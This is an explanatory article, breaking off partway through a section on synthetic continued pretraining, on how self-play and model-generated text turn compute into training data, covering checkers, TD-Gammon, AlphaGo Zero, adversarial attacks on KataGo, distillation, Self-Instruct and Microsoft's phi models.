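# Self-play and synthetic data: turning compute into training data

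## What does it mean to turn compute into training data?

Self-play and synthetic data are ways of training an AI system on examples produced by a computer rather than by people. In self-play, a system plays a game against itself or copies of itself and learns from the results. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training example, including text, that a model or another program made. Its opposite is human data, such as recorded games between experts, web pages, or photographs that people have labelled. Human data takes effort to collect and is limited for many subjects, but a computer can keep producing examples as long as someone pays for the chips and electricity.

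In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It combines an input, such as a board position or a stretch of text, with its parameters to produce an output, such as a chance of winning or a guess at the next word. A training example pairs an input with the output the model should give. In one training step, a program runs the model on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the targets, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step many times. The parameters usually start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

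In supervised learning, a program learns from examples for which people have supplied the right answers. The backgammon program Neurogammon is a simple case. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how it was trained on a database of recorded expert games. The training required both data and compute. The data existed because strong players had played those games. Compute is the amount of calculation used, measured in arithmetic operations or chip-hours.

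According to European Commission guidelines quoted in *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025), training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling the examples typically doubles the compute needed. But buying twice as many chips does not give a developer twice as many expert games. In ordinary supervised training, developers have to obtain compute and data separately, so it makes sense to ask which is in short supply.

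### Noughts and crosses against oneself

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct attempt first.

Take noughts and crosses. The model can be a plain table with one number for each position, standing for the result that X can expect from there: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a draw. The rules fix the numbers for finished games. Every unfinished position starts at 0.5, which amounts to knowing nothing. The program now plays both sides. On each turn it looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to, and picks the highest number when it is playing X and the lowest when it is playing O. Now and then it moves at random, so that it also visits positions it would otherwise avoid. After a move it corrects the number for the position it has just left:

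new value = old value + 0.1 × (value of the next position − old value)

Suppose X completes a row. The finished position is worth 1, so the value of the position just before it rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The next time a game passes through that position, the value of the one before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. With each game, the effect of the final result spreads a little further back through the table, until the values of early positions also reflect how games tend to end.

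One complete game of noughts and crosses is a rollout, a single full attempt by the model being trained. The few lines of code that check for three in a row are the verifier, the procedure that scores an attempt. The board, the legal moves and the verifier together make up the environment. These terms also apply outside games. For example, a rollout can be an attempt to write a piece of software, with a suite of tests as the verifier. A task is verifiable if a program can reliably score attempts at it without a person judging each one. Noughts and crosses is verifiable, and so is the software task if the tests are good enough.

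This program starts with no recorded games. It uses computation to generate thousands of games, which serve as its training data.

### Generation compute and learning compute

The calculation has two parts, generating the examples and fitting the model to them. A game that fills the board takes nine moves, with nine options on the first turn, eight on the second and so on, for a total of 45 look-ups. These look-ups are generation compute, and the nine corrections to the table are learning compute. Supervised training on human data uses only learning compute, because human experts generated the examples by playing.

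Compute used for learning clearly counts as compute, but compute used to generate training data can be counted either as compute or as a means of acquiring data. Suppose a laboratory spends nine tenths of its chip-hours playing games and one tenth learning from them, then publishes the games as a file. A second laboratory downloads the file, starts from the same random parameters, trains on the games in the same order and ends up with exactly the same model. The second laboratory would report a large dataset and a modest amount of compute, while the first would report ten times the compute and no dataset. Both reports would be accurate, because the first laboratory used its extra compute to produce the data that the second downloaded.

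European regulators have already had to decide which operations count as training compute, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, with specific exclusions. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. That is a sensible rule for identifying developers with a lot of resources, which is much of what the threshold is for, but it doesn't explain why the resulting model is good. Erben and colleagues warn that synthetic data and self-play blur the old boundaries between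 phases of development, and that the compute spent on the initial phase of training has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

### Checkers and backgammon

The practice is much older than the regulation. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program for an IBM 704 that improved by playing itself. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as mobility and control of the centre. One copy, Alpha, adjusted the weights, which were its parameters, during play. It compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and treated the difference as an error. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often (usually three times), the program set Alpha's largest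 weight to zero to help it escape a local optimum.

Samuel's program learned from very little data by present standards. The first test ran for 28 games, which averaged 68 moves each. About 20 moves per game led to a change in the weights, for a total of about 560 adjustments. The program played very poorly for the first seven games. Later, fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end, Samuel reported, it was approaching "a better-than-average player". A second, steadier version had played 42 games when he listed its weights. He concluded that a program could learn to play better than its author after 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

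Samuel also wrote that he had given the program the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features that might matter. The sense of direction included a fixed term that rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have gotten better and better at give-away checkers. Self-play can produce any number of games, but it can't determine which result people wanted.

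He even ran short of data. Another version of the program memorised positions with their scores, taken from self-play, games against people and published games. It had stored about 53,000 positions, and he estimated it would need at least twenty times as many to improve its middle game much. At its current rate, collecting them would take an "inordinate" amount of play, and therefore of machine time. He added in a footnote that a checkers master probably spends even longer getting good.

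The program later became known as a stronger player than it was. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey was not at that level, and he won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight. In a draft epilogue titled *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel credited both data and compute. He wrote that learning had gone much faster once he used human book games as a guide, but he also called the improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of any merit in the procedure.

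Self-play produced a much stronger result in backgammon. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a successor to his program Neurogammon. TD stands for temporal difference, the family of learning rules that includes the correction used in the noughts-and-crosses table. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, so TD-Gammon used a small neural network (a model built from layers of simple weighted sums) to estimate the value of a position. The network could apply what it had learned from one position to similar ones. It chose the moves for both sides from the first game, when its parameters were random. The early games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. But within a few thousand games, the network had learned the basics, such as hitting exposed pieces and not leaving its own exposed.

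After 200,000 games (later accounts give 300,000), a version that saw only the raw board, with no built-in backgammon knowledge, played about as well as Neurogammon. Neurogammon had both the expert games and a set of hand-made features, so self-play had replaced both. A dice roll allows about 20 legal moves, and the network scored each of them before choosing. At 55 moves a game, that works out to over 200 million evaluations to generate the games and about 11 million adjustments to learn from them.

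Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's features as well and went on training by self-play. The later versions took on some of the best human players:

| Version | Games of self-play | Games against experts | Net result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 40 | −1 |

More self-play probably accounts for some of the improvement in the last column, but the table cannot show how much. From version 2.0 on, the program also looked further ahead when choosing a move, and 40 games is a small sample for a dice game.

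Changes in how experts played are better evidence that the games contained something new. For about thirty years, experts had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", a bold placement of a single piece, so a program that had only copied their games would have learned to slot. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. Tesauro reports that a few top players tried that move in tournaments and did well, and that by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

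Tesauro doubted that self-play would work this well everywhere. He argued that the dice helped by pushing the program into varied positions and ensuring that even random play came to an end. In a game without chance, a system could settle into a narrow set of positions and a terrible strategy that happens to hold up against itself. He also pointed out that a computer can simulate a board game completely and so produce potentially unlimited experience, whereas someone learning to trade in a financial market may have only a fixed amount of historical data.

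### The credit question

People disagree about how much of AI's progress came from compute and how much came from data. Some mainly credit compute, since general methods kept improving as calculation grew cheaper and developers used more of it. Others mainly credit data, since a model can only learn what its examples contain and the big gains followed from larger and better collections of them. The dispute makes sense when compute and data come from different places. But TD-Gammon's 200,000 games were its training data, and most of its evaluations went into producing them, so someone who credits the games and someone who credits the calculation may be describing the same event. In such cases, the question may have no single answer until somebody specifies, for example, whether the compute used to generate data counts as compute or as data. It could also still have a good answer once we consider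 what came from outside, such as Samuel's list of features, the rules and the dice.

Three cases differ in how much the computer has to be given. Board games need the least, and the Go and chess programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero took them furthest. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes self-play methods as ones that "teach themselves which examples to learn from", and in a board game the rules determine who won. In model-written text, one language model produces the examples from which another learns, and no set of rules determines whether a paragraph is true or worth reading. RL on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems and programming, falls between the two because a program can check the answer, but the model has usually been trained on a great deal of human writing first.

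## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero make their own training data?

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games. A more general program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

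Like TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero play against themselves, adjust a neural network to fit those games, and play again with the adjusted network. The main difference is that they run a long search before every move of every training game. Each game therefore takes a lot of compute to produce, but the search gives the network much more to learn from than the final result alone.

### From a position to a training example

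*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for placing a stone on each of the 361 points and one for passing. A high probability means the move is worth looking at. The second, v, is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move. The network's parameters start out random.

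Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and records them as a branching tree. The search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. The program adds that position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update a running average for every move along the path. At each step of the path, it chooses the move with the highest score:

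score = Q + k × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the network gave it. The visits are the earlier simulations that included the move, and the constant k sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.5 and move B only 0.1, and the search has tried A 60 times and B 10 times. But the positions after A have averaged 0.1, while those after B have averaged 0.5. With k set to 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18. B scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/11, or about 0.59, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays high, B might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits.

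Each move's search probability is its share of the visits, and the full list of these probabilities is called π. In this example, B's probability is 0.75 in π, compared with 0.1 in the network's original output. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move has some chance of a visit.

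The same program plays both colours until both sides pass, one side's position is clearly lost, or the game reaches a length limit. The scoring rules then determine the winner. The program stores each position with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost. A game of 200 moves therefore yields 200 training examples.

### The loss and the next round of games

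Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how far the network's value was from the game's result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.

The sum runs over all moves a and compares the network's probabilities with the search's. It is smallest when the two match. In the example above, move B contributes −0.75 × log 0.1, or about 1.73. If training raised the network's probability for B to 0.75, that contribution would fall to about 0.22.

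The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages very large parameters, which tend to appear when a network fits the quirks of its examples too closely.

Game generation and training ran at the same time on different machines. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next 25,000 games. AlphaZero dropped this test. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it kept a single network and always generated games with the latest parameters.

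### Why search gives better targets than the network alone

The network's probabilities come from a single evaluation of the current position, while the search probabilities come from up to 1,600 evaluations of later positions, some of which are much easier to judge. Suppose the network gives a high probability to a move that loses a large group of stones five moves later. Its evaluation of the original position may not have reflected that danger, but once the search has played out the capture, the network only has to evaluate a position where the stones are already gone. The program can play out the capture because it has the rules, which determine the exact board position after any sequence of moves. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules also give the exact result.

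The search also makes the network's errors less harmful. A traditional chess program picks the best-rated move for each side at every step, so one badly wrong evaluation can determine its final choice. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors tend to cancel out.

Training then teaches the network to produce in one evaluation roughly what the search needed 1,600 to find. The next search starts from those better guesses, so it finds better moves with the same number of simulations. Search still adds a lot to the trained network's strength. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, Silver and colleagues rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without search. The lower rating is still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the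 European champion in 2015, which used search and ran on 176 graphics chips.

Most of the values inside the search come from the network, so searching with a random network achieves little. The results of finished games come from outside the network and correct its values, first for late positions and then for earlier ones, as in noughts and crosses. The search can still miss the best move, because if the network gives that move a tiny probability, 1,600 simulations may barely explore it.

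### The training runs

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used the smaller of two networks. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, again starting from random parameters. The AlphaZero figures below come from the 2017 preprint.

| Run | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Positions used in training | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 700,000 batches of 2,048 | 3 days |
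| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | 3.1 million batches of 2,048 | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 700,000 batches of 4,096 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 700,000 batches of 4,096 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 700,000 batches of 4,096 | 34 hours |

After 36 hours of training, the smaller AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while its opponent used 48.

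AlphaZero's short training times depended on a large number of chips. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The 2018 *Science* version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), reports different figures, including 16 training chips and a Go run of 13 days. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) noted that the number of Go games also rose, from 21 million to 140 million, and asked whether this was a typo. It probably wasn't, since DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* also gives 13 days, and more games would need more time. The chess and shogi numbers stayed the same.

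In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, then a champion program whose evaluation function people had designed and tuned. AlphaZero overtook it after about four hours of training. In a first match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, but Stockfish developer Tord Romstad objected to the settings, including a fixed minute per move and too little memory. DeepMind then ran a match of 1,000 games with longer time limits and hardware like that used in a computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

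### Counting generation and learning compute

We can estimate from the figures for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run how the compute was divided between making examples and learning from them. The figures don't include game length, so we assume an average of 200 moves. Each simulation needs about one network evaluation.

Generation: 4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 1.6 trillion evaluations

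Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion samples. A training pass takes more computation than an evaluation, because after running the network forwards the program has to work backwards through it to find how each parameter should change. A common rule of thumb is that the whole pass takes about as much computation as three evaluations.

Learning: 1.4 billion samples × 3 ≈ 4.3 billion evaluations

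Generating the data therefore took about 360 times as much compute as learning from it. The same calculation for TD-Gammon's first 200,000 games gives a ratio of only 6 or 7 to 1. Most of the difference comes from the search, since AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per turn while TD-Gammon scored around 20 legal moves.

The ratio of 360 to 1 is rough. The assumed game length may be too high, since the program resigned most games once they were clearly lost. *AlphaZero Results* (McAllester, 2020) puts the total thinking time of the run at about 8 years. At 0.4 seconds a move, that is about 130 moves a game, which lowers the ratio to about 240 to 1. The estimate also leaves out the 400-game tests of new networks, which would raise the ratio. 700 such tests would add about 280,000 games, or 6%.

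The ratio also depends on how the developers set up the run. AlphaZero's Go run used half as many simulations per move as AlphaGo Zero's, but larger training batches. Its ratio was about 390 to 1 if it played 21 million games, or about 2,600 to 1 if it played 140 million. Counting chips instead of evaluations gives 78 to 1 with the 64 training chips reported in the preprint, or about 310 to 1 with the 16 reported in *Science*. This is a weaker measure because the two generations of chip differ in speed.

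By any of these counts, learning used a small share of the compute. Anyone who already had the finished games, like the second laboratory in the earlier example, could have skipped the rest. Silver and colleagues did something similar when they took the final 2 million games from an AlphaGo Zero run as a fixed dataset and trained four network designs on it. Replacing the older AlphaGo's type of network with a residual network, a design from image recognition that lets information skip past layers, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both probabilities and values, instead of two separate ones, added about another 600. Network design therefore made a difference of about 1,200 points with the same games to learn from, so compute and data don't account for all of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

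### Self-play against human games

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as the smaller AlphaGo Zero to predict moves and results in human games from KGS, an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network, trained without human games. But with search, the self-play network was the better player within its first 24 hours of training.

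The network that was better at predicting human moves was worse at winning. Human games include mistakes, and a network that copies the games perfectly copies the mistakes too. AlphaGo Zero's training targets came from a search that was usually stronger than the network being trained, and they improved as the network did.

The two networks also differed in how well they predicted the winners of professional games. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network did better here too, but their table of errors shows that it did worse, with a mean squared error of 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network. If the table is right, self-play taught the network more about which positions win than human games did, even when the players were people.

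Far more compute went into producing AlphaGo Zero's data, so the comparison doesn't show that a self-play game is more useful for training than a human game. The number of games mattered too. When training on human games, the researchers gave the result term in the loss only a hundredth of its usual weight, because otherwise the network overfitted, learning the particular games instead of what generally leads to a win. A game has hundreds of positions but only one result, so the network has far fewer results than moves to learn from. With self-play the researchers could weight both terms equally, which they attribute to having more data.

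The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days also played AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and won by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and network architecture but started from a network trained on human games. The result shows that DeepMind could produce a stronger player without human games. However, Master also used hand-made features and a hand-made way of playing out games during its search, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

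### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn another game. The program had the exact rules, including which moves are legal. Its scoring method worked even if a game stopped before the players had settled their borders, a case the usual human methods don't handle well. It received the board as a 19 × 19 grid, along with the previous seven positions and whose turn it was. The developers also built in that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, which let them turn each position into eight training examples.

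Go's symmetry shows how knowledge can substitute for data. Chess doesn't have this symmetry, so AlphaZero doesn't use it, even for Go. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. But AlphaZero had also generated many more games, 140 million against 4.9 million by the later count. The extra compute may have made up for not using the symmetry.

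For chess, the network's input included castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, which the rules depend on. The developers ended very long games as draws and adjusted the random noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. None of this gave the program information about which positions are good, whereas the list of features and the reward for having more pieces in Samuel's checkers program did.

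People also chose the network architecture, the search method and the loss, and tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run. For the 40-day run, they tuned the settings again using the network from the three-day run. So "starting from random parameters" accurately describes the network but not the whole project, which drew on decades of work on search and neural networks.

### Without the rules, and with human games again

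MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, doesn't have the rules available during its search, so it learns a substitute. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, and another part predicts how those numbers would change after a given move. The search then runs on the predicted numbers instead of actual boards. Training adjusts the whole network so that its predictions of results, moves and rewards match the games it has played. MuZero reached AlphaZero's level in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and also learned to play Atari video games.

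MuZero's environment still included the rules. In every actual game, separate software enforced them, provided the list of legal moves and determined the winner. A developer could therefore use the method where nobody can write down the rules in advance, but would still need an environment that responds correctly for the system to practise in. A board game environment takes a few lines of code, but many real tasks would require trying things out in the world, which is slower than computation and sometimes expensive.

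AlphaStar, also from 2019, plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with much of the map hidden. A player has a huge number of possible actions at each moment and needs thousands of them to win, so a program that starts by acting at random almost never produces a sensible game. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate recordings of human players, then improved it by having many versions play one another. During that later training, DeepMind also penalised it for moving too far from human play. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players.

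The human games gave the StarCraft program a starting point good enough that it could learn from its own games. They weren't needed to define success, because StarCraft has a clear winner, as Go does. In Go, random play was enough to start with, because even random games end in a scored board after a few hundred moves.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Researchers later found a way to beat programs like AlphaGo Zero, which had seemed to answer Tesauro's worry about self-play in games without dice.

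KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, but with changes that greatly reduce the compute needed for training, such as having its network also predict who will own each point of the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). This attacker started from random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

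The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, when the scoring rules put the attacker ahead. This worked when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked the trick by stopping KataGo from passing while the result was still open, then trained a new attacker. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, which can take more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

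Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, and most of what it learned seems specific to this weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be certain to win.

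In typical losses, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. People have used the same trick to beat other strong Go programs. Wang and colleagues also describe another team's attack on a replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations a move.

KataGo's training games probably gave it too little reason to learn about rings. It already had the rules of capture, which are the same for a ring as for any other group. But an opponent with the same blind spot would rarely build a ring and attack it correctly. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that the program can find by playing itself, and this apparently wasn't one of them. Millions more games don't help much if they still don't include the positions that expose the weakness.

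Adding the missing examples helped to some extent, as it should if their absence was the cause. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing rings. In one test at 32 simulations a move, the original attacker then lost all 50 games. But after further training against the retrained KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations a move, using a slight variation on the same trick.

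Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. One was further training on ring positions by KataGo's developer. A new attacker beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even at 65,536 simulations a move. Another attacker exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version, getting it to give away two stones in a way that brought a dead group back to life. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations a move, but fewer when KataGo searched more.

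The researchers also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, won 81% at 512 simulations. It won only 4% when KataGo searched more deeply, at 4,096 simulations, so the defence had some effect.

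Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older type might learn a local rule for judging whether groups survive, which might fail on large rings. The transformer version, trained only on its own games, lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker at 65,536 simulations. This makes the network type an unlikely explanation for the weakness. They suggest that self-play itself is a likely remaining explanation, but they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

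They do think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the weakness. Those attacks would also be synthetic data, but from an opponent trying to win in a different way. AlphaStar's developers had included such opponents in training, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this approach may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though it takes more compute. In the nine-round experiment, for example, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to withstand them.

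## What does a model gain from text that another model wrote?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A trained model can also write text by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it. Developers can therefore use more compute to generate more text, much as DeepMind did to generate more games of Go.

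The rules of Go settle who won each game, but nothing guarantees that a generated paragraph about the French Revolution is true. Its facts come from the generator's training data or from a document in its prompt, and anything else in it may be wrong. The methods below differ in whether they give the new model facts it lacked, restate facts it already had access to, or filter out bad examples.

### Distillation and Self-Instruct

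In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to produce answers collected from another model, the teacher. Alpaca, an early chatbot, was trained this way. Its developers generated the questions automatically and took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023).

Distillation can give the student new facts, because the teacher may have been trained on text that the student wasn't. Some of those facts may be hard to get any other way. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* notes that OpenAI says it has deleted GPT-3's original training datasets, so GPT-3's outputs may reflect books that later models were never trained on.

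A student can also gain from the teacher's computation. If a chess engine searches millions of positions to choose each move, a student can learn to predict those moves without searching. AlphaGo Zero's network learned this way from the moves its own search chose. A student can also learn from a teacher's worked solutions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training small models on the step-by-step reasoning of larger ones.

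*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples that GPT-3 had written, so it didn't need a stronger model as a teacher. The researchers started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, such as a question with its answer. At each step, their program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and asked for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an example input and output for each new instruction. The program discarded instructions that were too long, too short, about images, or overlapped too much with existing ones. The final set had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

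The data wasn't very accurate. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were right in every part. Yet training on it raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference answer. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8.

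Since GPT-3 wrote the examples, they can't have contained facts it lacked, apart from any in the 175 seed tasks. The original GPT-3 usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. Fine-tuning probably taught it what an answer looks like, and even wrong answers in the right format help with that. Training on a large human-made set of similar tasks worked better, with a score of 49.5, and using both sets raised the score to 51.6.

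### Rewriting web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite passages from C4, a large collection of web text. It rewrote some in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because longer ones tended to lose information. New models pretrained on equal amounts of original and rewritten text reached the same performance about three times as fast as models trained on the original text alone.

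A 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 85 billion tokens of web text plus rewrites of it. It averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.3% for a model trained on twice as much web text without rewrites. On five tests of specialised knowledge, it averaged 45.5%, about the same as TinyLlama, which was trained on a trillion tokens. Maini and colleagues concluded that synthetic data "can not impart 'new knowledge'" and only speeds up learning.

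One of their results doesn't fit that conclusion well. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, while models trained on C4 scored about 34%. The researchers suggest that Mistral may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the pages. If so, the new model also gained some of Mistral's knowledge, and the method was partly distillation.

Rewriting the text took more compute than training on it. Producing 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours. The researchers estimate that training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 6,000, though the training speed they report implies nearly 11,000. Generation therefore used roughly two to four times as much compute as training, compared with hundreds of times as much for AlphaGo Zero. Developers can also reuse the rewritten text to train many models.

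### Writing textbooks

Microsoft's phi models learned largely from text that a model wrote from scratch instead of rephrasing an existing page. For phi-1, a code-writing model described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues first filtered human data. GPT-4 rated the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, and a small classifier trained on those ratings cut 35 billion tokens of public code to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

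With 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short functions from a description. That was slightly better than the 47% reported for GPT-3.5, the model that had written its textbooks. Results for a smaller version, with 350 million parameters, suggest where the improvement came from:

| Training data | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered public code | 12.19% |
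| Filtered code | 17.68% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% |
| Filtered code, textbooks and exercises | 45% |

The exercises helped far more than the textbooks did. Like the problems in the HumanEval test, they were short functions to complete from a description, so some of the gain may have come from practising the format. Gunasekar and colleagues checked the exercises for problems similar to the test's, but that wouldn't remove the advantage of a familiar format.

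A model asked repeatedly for a textbook tends to produce nearly the same one each time. To get variety, the researchers specified different topics and readers for the textbooks and different function names for the exercises. For the next model, phi-1.5, Microsoft's team chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens from them. Nearly 80% of its training data was synthetic, and the rest was filtered code written by people. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) concludes that making a good dataset "demands more than raw computational power", because people have to find gaps in its coverage and choose topics to fill them. The later phi-4 also relied heavily on synthetic data, but the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes using human text both to supplement that data and as seeds for generating it.

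Generated textbooks can teach the student model facts that the generator has learned, along with any mistakes the generator makes. They can't supply facts that are in neither the generator nor its prompts.

### Restating a small collection many times

Suppose a company wants a model to know the contents of a few hundred internal reports. Training on the reports directly works badly, because models typically need to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) generated those forms automatically in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. Continued pretraining means giving a pretrained model more next-token training, usually on specialised text.

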